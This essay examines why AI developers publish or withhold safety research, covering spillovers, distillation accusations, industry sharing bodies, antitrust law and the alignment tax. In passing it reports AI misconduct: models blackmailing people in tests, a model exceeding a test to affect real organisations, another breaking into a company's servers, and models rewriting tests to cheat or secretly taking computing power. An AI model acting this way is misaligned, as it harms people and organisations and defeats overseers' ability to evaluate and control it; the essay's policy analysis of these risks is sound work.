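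One reader objected in the comments that this applies only to everyday failures. A customer bears a tiny part of the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, so a 10% lower chance of causing one would persuade hardly anyone to choose A's model, and A loses no sales by publishing research that prevents catastrophes. The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that secretly takes computing power for its own purposes may be an early sign of something catastrophic, but it also adds to someone's computing bill.

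Expected regulation is another reason to delay publication. If a law is likely to require some standard of safety, a company that already meets it will take customers from those that don't, and will take more if its competitors have no paper to learn from. But until the law takes effect, those competitors keep operating without the method, which is a drawback even if it would be good for only the safest company to operate afterward.

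Companies also want to avoid embarrassment. Publishing a method that a company finds too expensive to use may lead people to ask why it isn't using it, and a paper about an unsolved problem draws attention to the problem. After Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people and reported users to the authorities, another commenter complained that the press had punished the one company open enough to publish such results. Others disagreed about whether Anthropic had presented the reporting as a fault or a feature. Anthropic still publishes bad news. In 2026 it issued its own account of how Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a test and affected real organisations, although AISI, which ran the test, already knew about it.

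The hardest publication decisions involve findings that make models more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began as an alignment technique. It also made chatbots profitable, and that money paid for more capability research. A company might withhold a similar result to avoid speeding up capability progress across the industry, or to keep the advantage for itself, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Withholding instructions for defeating a released model's safeguards is easier to justify, since they mostly help attackers.

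Much safety work may go unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team doesn't have, and many useful improvements are small pieces of engineering that nobody thinks are worth writing up. The post's author thought such reasons probably accounted for most unpublished safety work. Companies can also share findings privately, so a result that never appears in a paper may still reach some rivals.

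### Why there may be too little to publish

A has to pay for its research before it can publish or withhold anything, and it has no commercial reason to pay for benefits that go to its rivals. Economists call such benefits *spillovers*. Let *c* be the cost of a piece of research, *b* its value to the firm that does it and *s* its value to everyone else. The research is worth doing if *b* + *s* > *c*, but the firm will do it only if *b* > *c*, so worthwhile research goes undone when *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

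For example, suppose a training method that stops models from cheating costs $25 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of three developers, A, B and C. Together they would gain $60 million. But if A planned to publish the method, it would spend $25 million to gain $20 million, so it wouldn't start the project. If keeping the method secret would win A another $10 million from its rivals' customers, the project would be profitable, but B's and C's models would go on cheating. A patent, the usual compromise, lets an inventor publish an invention and still charge for it, but it would not help much here because A couldn't easily tell whether B was using the method.

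If AI agents cut the cost of the research from $25 million to $5 million, A profits from doing it even if it publishes everything. But A could instead use the agents' computing power to make its own models more capable. The true cost to A is the value of what it gives up by using that computing power for safety, which in a close race may be much more than $5 million.

Trout argues that the shortfall is worst for research on catastrophes. Companies work hard to stop models making things up, because an unreliable product sells badly, and they have refined RLHF extensively. Research on rare disasters has high upfront costs and brings no dependable advantage over competitors. A shared reputation can further weaken the motive to do it, because a firm that takes few precautions still benefits from more careful firms' good name.

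The evidence for this is indirect. Trout cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said safety research should have more priority or much more, but the survey didn't measure what companies spend on it or what more spending would achieve. Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research. The theory is sound but limited, and the evidence doesn't show exactly how large the shortfall is.

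### What the companies actually do

Most of the evidence about publication is testimony from people who have worked at the companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. He was describing work mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company published most of its research on threats to humanity's survival, so both could be right.

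Gao later acknowledged that an average colleague might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such threats. Gao and Adler are the best witnesses in *On closed-door AI safety research* because they are named and describe what they saw firsthand, though each saw only part of a large company. The post also quotes an unnamed former policy researcher, who said that approval had become harder to get over the years, particularly for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. That fits Adler's account, but readers cannot check it.

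The main evidence on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting intended to protect the company's competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary, adds that the rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals.

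Seven sources are good evidence that the rules existed, but weaker evidence that they affected safety research, because the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI and a safety paper might not count as one. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also relays the researchers' claim that the company held back work showing poor performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, which bears more directly on safety. The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by about six months, so a safety paper embargoed for six months might appear only after other developers had released the models that needed it.

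The account of Anthropic, which comes from two unnamed employees, is the weakest of the three. In late 2023, one told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both worked there when they spoke, so they may have been inclined to describe the company favorably.

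The post's author was confident that the companies keep some safety research to themselves but much less confident about their reasons. The author ends by proposing a count of each company's safety papers over several years, which would be firmer evidence. But the count would leave out unpublished research, so a company with twice as many safety papers as its rival might be more open or might do twice as much safety research.

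All this testimony dates from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on AI's share of their research. That openness is welcome, but a rival can't learn how to train a safer model from these figures.

### Crash records and safety belts

Makers of driverless cars face the same choice over records of crashes and near-crashes, which they rarely share even though sharing could make every company's cars safer. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve insiders from twelve organisations in 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). All twelve saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that many driverless cars in the San Francisco area were collecting the same data over and over. Privacy, the most common objection, proved manageable because most of the companies already blurred faces, and the researchers suspected that it was sometimes an excuse.

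Interviewees worried about how much the records would reveal. A competitor could learn from them what a company counts as dangerous, how it builds its software and where its cars fail. The records might also raise questions about who was legally responsible for an accident. One interviewee's team had learned to look for a person lying on the ground, as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Other companies might not have thought of this. Another interviewee worked at a company with 600 to 700 people labelling data. After that much work, companies saw the results as their property, even though the interviewees accepted that road safety was a public good.

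A's collection of honest and dishonest programs resembles those crash records. It would show B which tasks A trains on and where A's model is weak, so it may be the last thing A agrees to share. Volvo, by contrast, gave up its patent on the original safety belt, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. Nearly all of the belt's value is in the idea, and a rival carmaker could learn most of what it needed by looking at one.

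The comparison is imperfect because driverless-car companies have to demonstrate safety before putting cars on the road, which makes safety a large part of what they compete on. An AI company can usually release a model first and improve it later. That should make AI companies less secretive about safety for now, and more secretive if laws or customers begin to demand it. The researchers also interviewed only twelve people, found through professional contacts, which is enough to show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

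Some interviewees suggested getting around the problem by having companies train a common model, each on its own private data. The model would learn from every company's accidents without the records leaving the companies that own them. AI developers could in principle train a common monitor for cheating in the same way, though each would still have to trust the others to be honest about their data.

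### Abilities travel more easily than safeguards

A developer can learn from another company's model through distillation, without a paper or that company's consent. It opens accounts with the company, sends the model a great many tasks and trains its own model on the answers. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

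Anthropic later made a much larger accusation, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to the radio station WDEZ. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the replies as training data.

Anthropic wrote that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the way distillation works supports this. Some of A's safeguards are separate programs that detect dangerous requests, which stay on A's computers. Others are behaviors A has trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons. C copies these only if its tasks bring them out and it keeps the refusals in its training data. A company that wants coding answers has little reason to ask about weapons.

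A developer that copies another's model can also replace the original limits with its own. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's writing to train in restrictions that Anthropic had not chosen.

C's model may still pick up some good behaviour from A's. If A's model has stopped cheating, C's model will learn from honest programs. DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers, which would pass on some of Claude's judgement about what makes a good answer. But C will probably go on to train its model by trial and reward, and the cheating can return if C's automatic tests are as easy to fool as before. A's advance is its training method, which C can't learn from the model's answers.

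It is unclear how much of the good behaviour survives distillation. Anthropic gave no test results to support its claim. A Just Security article makes the more cautious claim that safeguards do not "reliably accompany" capabilities into distilled models. Its authors also have a stake in the argument, because they support a bill that would help American companies act together against distillation.

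The accusations are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said it had used network addresses and details of the requests to trace the accounts to particular companies with high confidence. It also said that industry partners had sometimes seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for export controls on chips.

In September, American intelligence and security agencies made the same charge against six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to Anthropic's original three, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

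The accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more doubtful. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. AI experts objected that he had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee pointed out that K3 had appeared only about two weeks after Fable's public release. That is far too little time to train a frontier model from scratch, but it might be enough for a final round of training on another model's answers. The timing also doesn't rule out distillation from older versions of Claude.

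If the accusations are roughly right, A's abilities begin to reach C as soon as A sells access to its model. A can slow this down, but only by making things somewhat worse for its honest customers. In April Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they had to balance prevention against easy access. Kratsios was more hopeful. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves.

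A's alignment method, by contrast, reaches C only if A publishes enough of it and C has people willing and able to use it. If A delays the paper for six months but keeps selling the model, C can keep copying abilities that make its own models more dangerous without having the research that might make them safer.

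## Sharing between companies and the limits of antitrust law

A company that doesn't want to publish a method can still share it privately with another company. This suits research that is awkward to publish, such as a log of failed experiments or a monitor that attackers could learn to fool, and it lets the company choose who gets the method. The leading American developers already have a channel for private exchanges. But they are competitors, and private arrangements between competitors have faced scrutiny under American antitrust law since 1890.

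### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company, as Just Security pointed out. No Chinese developer is a member either. In the three-developer example, B, the rich company across town, would probably belong to the Forum, but C, which accounted for most of the danger, almost certainly would not.

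In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, gave three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
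- *Threats* are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it, including who might try and how.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

All three categories describe dangers, and none mentions alignment methods. A could use the first to warn B that A's own coding model had learned to rewrite tests, because that is a flaw that keeps the model from working as intended, and B's model may have it too. B would then know what to look for and might start work on a fix months earlier. But the training method A used to fix its model doesn't clearly belong in any category.

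Later publications make the boundary less clear. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". A safety protocol might be a way of training a model or a rule about which employees can see a dangerous answer. The publication was more specific about documents and test datasets for handling "dual-use" requests, which could serve either honest research or an attack. These materials address people who misuse a model rather than a model that has the wrong goals.

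In May the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) listed nine permitted uses of the information members receive. The rules are fairly permissive about these uses, though strict about what members can share. Members may use the information for safety research and in training, for example by generating artificial examples to correct a known safety gap. So if company A warns company B about cheating, B may use the warning to train its own models not to cheat.

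Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can check how much alignment work passes through it, because its agreement is not public. Felstead (2025) noted in a long legal analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the sharing mechanism is also unclear. Outsiders don't know whether a member that takes information has to give any, or whether the "enhanced safety protocols" included even one training method. The Forum wrote that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it didn't name one. It has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but less reason to withhold a count of how many members changed the way they train their models, which would be good evidence of adoption and wouldn't help an attacker.

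The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members. Bringing in a careless company like C could improve safety more than further sharing among the six, but it would be harder because members would have to trust the newcomer not to leak the information or use it to catch up.

### Testing a rival's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated without going through the Forum. Each company ran its internal alignment tests on the other's publicly released models and published its findings. They did this partly to show that competitors could cooperate in this way.

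A company's own tests are likely to have blind spots, partly because the people who write them often know how its models were supposed to turn out. A competitor's staff have different habits and no reason to be lenient. If company A's testers find that company B's model cheats by rewriting tests, B can no longer assume that only A's models cheat, and it has a reason to look for a fix.

But the companies shared less than it might seem, because each ran its own tests and could share the results without sharing the tests. A company that sees only this year's score on the other's test for cheating can't run that test on next year's model. The exercise also didn't require either company to explain how it trains its models.

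The models were also already on the market, so customers might have encountered any fault before the testers found it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared that regulators would scrutinize work on unreleased ones more closely. That is possible, but they also had a commercial reason, since access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what a company was about to sell. Most companies would want to keep that secret even if there were no antitrust law.

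### A standards body without a government

The cooperation became more ambitious in September 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. He spoke three days after Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers.

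That organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. The AI version is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke the story in late September and reported that the companies aimed to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. That period had not ended by early December.

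Such a body could spread A's method without A telling anyone how it works. If the standard included a good test for cheating, B would have to pass it, which would give B a reason to develop a fix or ask A for one. This would only work if the test were hard enough, and the companies that would have to pass it are also designing the body.

FINRA also has powers that the AI body may lack. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and is supervised by a federal agency. Nobody has said what the AI body could do to a developer that broke its rules, and C could decline to join. A standard that binds only the three companies that wrote it would raise safety at companies that were already trying, but would do little about the least safe developers.

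Antitrust lawyers worry when three market leaders agree on what a product must do before anyone can sell it, because a small competitor might not be able to afford the tests.

### How antitrust law discourages sharing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A developer can decide by itself to hold back a model for three months, but if it agrees with another developer that both will hold back their models, they may have broken the law.

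Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that most safety collaboration would survive that weighing if challenged.

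On this account, A's giving B an alignment method looks fairly safe, because it involves no prices and B ends up with a better product. The legal risk comes from the other information that tends to be shared with the method. A's engineer might explain that checking every program added three weeks to the training of a model that A hopes to launch in March. B then knows roughly when A will launch and can plan around it. Exchanges of sensitive information can help competitors coordinate without a formal agreement, and a plaintiff might argue that this one did. Letting B test an unreleased model raises the same problem, since B can infer a good deal about A's plans from what the model can do.

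Agreements about output are much riskier under antitrust law. Suppose A and B agree that neither will release a coding model until it has trained the model with A's method. An antitrust lawyer would see two competitors agreeing to keep products off the market, even though the agreement is close to ideal as a way of getting an alignment advance adopted.

Felstead compares four ways to arrange "coordinated pausing", in which developers stop work on certain models when one of them fails a test for dangerous abilities. The work stops in all four, but the antitrust risk depends heavily on the legal form. If each developer pauses on its own, the risk is small. If they sign a contract to pause together, it is considerable. If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them when to stop, they have a better argument that the rule of reason should apply, though a court might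 still see one firm's test results as suppressing another firm's output. If a law requires the pause, they face no antitrust risk.

The same difficulty affects a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting would need the other company's consent, and Felstead argued that the two together might amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is too vague for anyone to be sure, and OpenAI may never act on it. Still, a leading developer has promised to help a competitor in the situation where help would matter most, and it might need legal clearance to do so.

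Good intentions are a weak defence, and a safety benefit may not help the companies much, because courts applying the rule of reason mostly consider effects on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. Just Security concluded that safety justifications "do not fare well" for restraints of this kind.

The government also cannot give companies complete reassurance, because federal agencies' assurances do not stop others from suing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general can too, and private parties, including competitors, can sue for three times their losses.

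A small legal risk can stop an exchange because A gains so little from it. Suppose sharing the method with B is worth $2 million to A, mostly in goodwill and a lower chance of an accident that embarrasses the whole industry. If sharing also carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million, and A keeps the method to itself. B would gain $20 million, but that doesn't affect A's decision unless B pays for the method. The figures are invented, but a company's lawyers face a similar choice, and they have another reason to be cautious because nobody blames them for accidents that sharing might have prevented.

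In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024 and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal, so Felstead thought the agency might be willing to write new guidelines.

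The remaining official routes are slow or narrow. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, about as long as the leading American companies' lead over foreign ones. A separate statute guarantees that joint research will be judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the government. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, and it applies only to work under a contract, so it does not cover an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and calls a friend at another company.

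### Whether the law is really the obstacle

Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. This is a little surprising because, according to Just Security, OpenAI and several other developers have named antitrust as a barrier for years. OpenAI's lawyers may now distinguish between agreeing on standards, which competitors in many industries do, and agreeing to slow down.

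Many antitrust specialists also dislike the idea of an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous experts' views on whether companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One wrote that industries have long used safety as a pretext for setting anticompetitive standards. Another thought direct regulation of AI was the better remedy, since the developers had shown that their own incentives were not enough.

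The experts were considering agreements to delay products, which raise a harder legal question than sharing A's method. If the rule of reason can allow such an agreement, it can surely allow one company to explain to another how to stop a model from cheating. The experts' answers are therefore good evidence that sharing methods is already lawful. They are weaker evidence that companies will feel free to do it, and several of the experts wanted guidance for that reason.

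The best evidence that fear of antitrust law changes behaviour concerns distillation. The companies would all gain by pooling what they know about the accounts that copy their models this way, such as where the traffic comes from and what the prompts look like. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had needed a "fairly conservative approach" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Rivalry can't easily explain this, since they all want to stop the same copiers.

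This doesn't show that the law stops A from sharing its method. Companies that act together against distillation may end up refusing the same customers, which looks like a boycott and is legally riskier than explaining a training technique. Rivalry alone could explain why companies don't share alignment methods. Antitrust could be an excuse for AI companies, as privacy may have been for the makers of driverless cars, because a manager can cite it instead of admitting that he wants to keep the advantage. Just Security argued strongly for changing the law, but accepted that competition and personal rivalries might also limit cooperation.

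Supporters of a change point to computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to tell competitors about hacking threats because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and in 2015 Congress passed a specific exemption. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law clear enough for lawyers to advise companies quickly. It came twenty months after the agencies' statement, and at the current pace of AI research, a method for one generation of models is likely to become outdated sooner than that.

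### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. It follows the 2015 exemption for computer security. Companies would get protection when they work together on any of six risks, which concern the potential for AI to do the following:

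1. fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by one of them or an organisation it controls, in a way that seriously threatens American national security;
2. substantially help somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
3. disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health;
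4. substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, evaluate, control or shut down the AI, including through deceptive or evasive behaviour;
5. improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of the dangers above;
6. be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks and give one another "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and personnel. Such assistance is almost exactly what a published paper leaves out. Under the bill, A could lend B the engineer who can recognize when the model has begun to hide its cheating, and the programs A used to train its monitor.

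Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why the companies' products were late.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove, by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. A company that received help would also need internal controls to limit the use of that help for other purposes. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would not be protected, even as part of an exchange of information or assistance. Even companies that proved their good faith could lose in court if the government showed that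 their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

| What A and B do | Present law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A explains its training method to B | Probably lawful, but with no official guidance | Protected if the exclusive purpose is to reduce a covered risk |
| A lends B staff, software and data | Probably lawful if it reveals no sensitive commercial plans | Protected on the same condition |
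| They test each other's unreleased models | More doubtful, because the models reveal future products | Protected on the same condition |
| They agree to release nothing until both use the method | Possibly illegal whatever the reason | Protected on the same condition if they notify the Justice Department first |
| They agree on a minimum price for safer models | Illegal | Still illegal |

The bill doesn't mention alignment, but the fourth risk is close to a definition of misalignment. A model that rewrites the test used to judge it is behaving deceptively and making itself harder for its developer to evaluate. The bill also covers the *potential* for this during training, so A and B wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. A lawyer could reasonably argue that A's method reduces a covered risk, and the argument would be stronger if the cheating threatened the developer's control. If the model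 had only made up a few footnotes, it would be hard to argue that anyone's ability to oversee it had fallen "substantially".

The exclusive-purpose condition is harder to meet. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of the companies' activities to serve any other purpose, but B would want A's method for commercial reasons even if it cared nothing about safety. A court might accept that B's purpose was safety and that the commercial gain was a side effect. It might also find emails showing that B's sales department had asked for the method first. The protection is therefore most secure for tools that only a safety team would want, such as a test for models that misbehave when nobody is watching. It is least secure for advances like human-feedback training, which made models both safer and more useful. Competitors have the strongest commercial reasons to adopt these dual-benefit advances.

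The condition also makes it awkward for A to charge for the method. If B paid $10 million for it, the payment would solve the problem of funding research that mainly benefits others, but it would also be evidence that A had another purpose in sharing. The bill removes one deterrent to sharing but adds no incentive, and companies could still keep their methods secret.

The bill would also do little to reach C if C is Chinese, because it treats AI development by China, and by companies that China owns, controls or directs, as one of the risks that American companies may cooperate against. A smaller American developer would benefit more, because the protection doesn't depend on belonging to the Forum and a start-up can't spare much time for legal reviews.

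### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In June Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered nearly the same exemption for the House's version of the bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His text was less reassuring to companies, because they would lose the exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC simply determined that they weren't acting in good faith. A senator also filed a version, but GovInfo, the government's publishing service, recorded it as ordered "to lie on the table", which means the Senate had not yet taken it up.

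By September the exemption's status was unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had folded it into the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) said senators had secured it earlier in the year, before negotiations. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the full House had passed by mid-October with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 12 November Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026), so the bill was not yet final and companies still had no exemption to rely on.

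The politics had also become harder. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry was that the leading companies wanted to protect their position. That is a fair concern about agreements to delay products. It applies much less to sharing an alignment method, which makes a competitor stronger, but both kinds of cooperation are in the same bill and may fail together.

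### What airlines share

Lehane defended the talks with Anthropic and Google by citing the precedent of the airline industry, where companies have long helped one another on safety. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and they have less reason to fear the consequences because NASA does not regulate airlines. Airlines also pool flight data through an independent organisation that removes identifying details, so all of them can learn from one airline's near miss.

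AI developers could copy much of this. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers would benefit from a detailed account of how such incidents happen. The Frontier Model Forum drew a similar lesson from older industries, arguing that voluntary sharing works better than compulsory reporting for near misses and early warning signs, and that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme can expose them to new reporting duties.

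The airline precedent supports exchanging warnings better than it supports the other things the AI companies want to do. Airlines can tell one another about a faulty sensor without agreeing on how many flights to cancel, so their safety work mostly avoids the antitrust problem of restricting output. They also lose little by sharing, because passengers rarely choose an airline for its safety record, whereas A may be selling its model partly on the promise that it doesn't cheat.

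Airlines also buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. When one airline finds a fault in a common type of aircraft, the manufacturer can design a repair that works on every aircraft of that type. A and B are more like two manufacturers with different designs. Even if A told B everything and no lawyer objected, B's engineers would have to fit the method into their own training process, and they wouldn't know until they tried how much time and computing power this would take or how much ability their model would lose.

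## What an alignment technique costs the developer that adopts it

A developer that knows about another developer's training method, has the staff to rebuild it and faces no legal obstacle still has to decide whether the method is worth its alignment tax, which is the money, speed or capability it would give up by using the method. Researchers have measured parts of this tax for several techniques, with results ranging from a severe loss of capability to a net gain.

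### What makes up the tax

The LessWrong reference entry *Alignment tax* describes the two extremes of such a tax. With no tax, an aligned model performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax, aligning a model makes it useless, so the developer must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of a proposal to build no AI stronger than that of 2010. Such weak AI could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because its tax is far too high, given how valuable stronger systems are.

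For most techniques, the tax is some mixture of six costs:

- *Engineering*: B's staff have to build the monitor and connect it to B's training system.
- *Computing*: some safeguards run every time a customer uses the model.
- *Lost capability*: the model may get worse at mathematics or programming.
- *Refused requests*: the model may turn away harmless customers along with dangerous ones.
- *Delay*: the model reaches the market later.
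- *Training gains forgone*: the developer may have to give up a kind of training that would have improved the model.

Engineering costs about the same whether a firm has a thousand customers or a billion, so it is a heavier burden for a start-up, whereas computing costs grow with use. Delay does the most harm in a close race, where a month can be a fifth of a firm's lead. Companies seldom estimate how much money they lose to delay, though Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, according to CEO Interviews, a site that summarises interviews.

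Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, considered ways of reducing the alignment tax, which he distinguished from getting developers to pay it. The difference matters for adoption because each developer has to be persuaded separately to pay the tax, and some may never agree. A technique with a lower tax helps every developer that learns of it, including those willing to accept only a very small one.

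### When alignment improved the product

In 2022, OpenAI measured an alignment tax, which is a loss of capability caused by alignment training. It had turned GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it was given, into one that followed instructions. It hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own, then used RLHF to train the model towards the answers they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. The researchers wanted to avoid such losses because they encourage people to use more capable, unaligned models.

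While training the model on human rankings, the researchers also kept training it on the ordinary text that GPT-3 had learned from. This reduced the drops in performance on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on the common-sense test, though it remained behind on translation and two reading tests. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler, but never fully restored the reading scores.

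The alignment training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.) The contractors preferred the aligned model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an aligned model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. The tests had exaggerated the loss because they mostly measured classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models.

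OpenAI's model did slightly worse on the tests but became a much better product, because the training taught it to do what customers asked, which is what they pay for. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe brings in no such return, so the result is a poor guide to what developers will give up by adopting most of the harder alignment work.

### Filters that read every conversation

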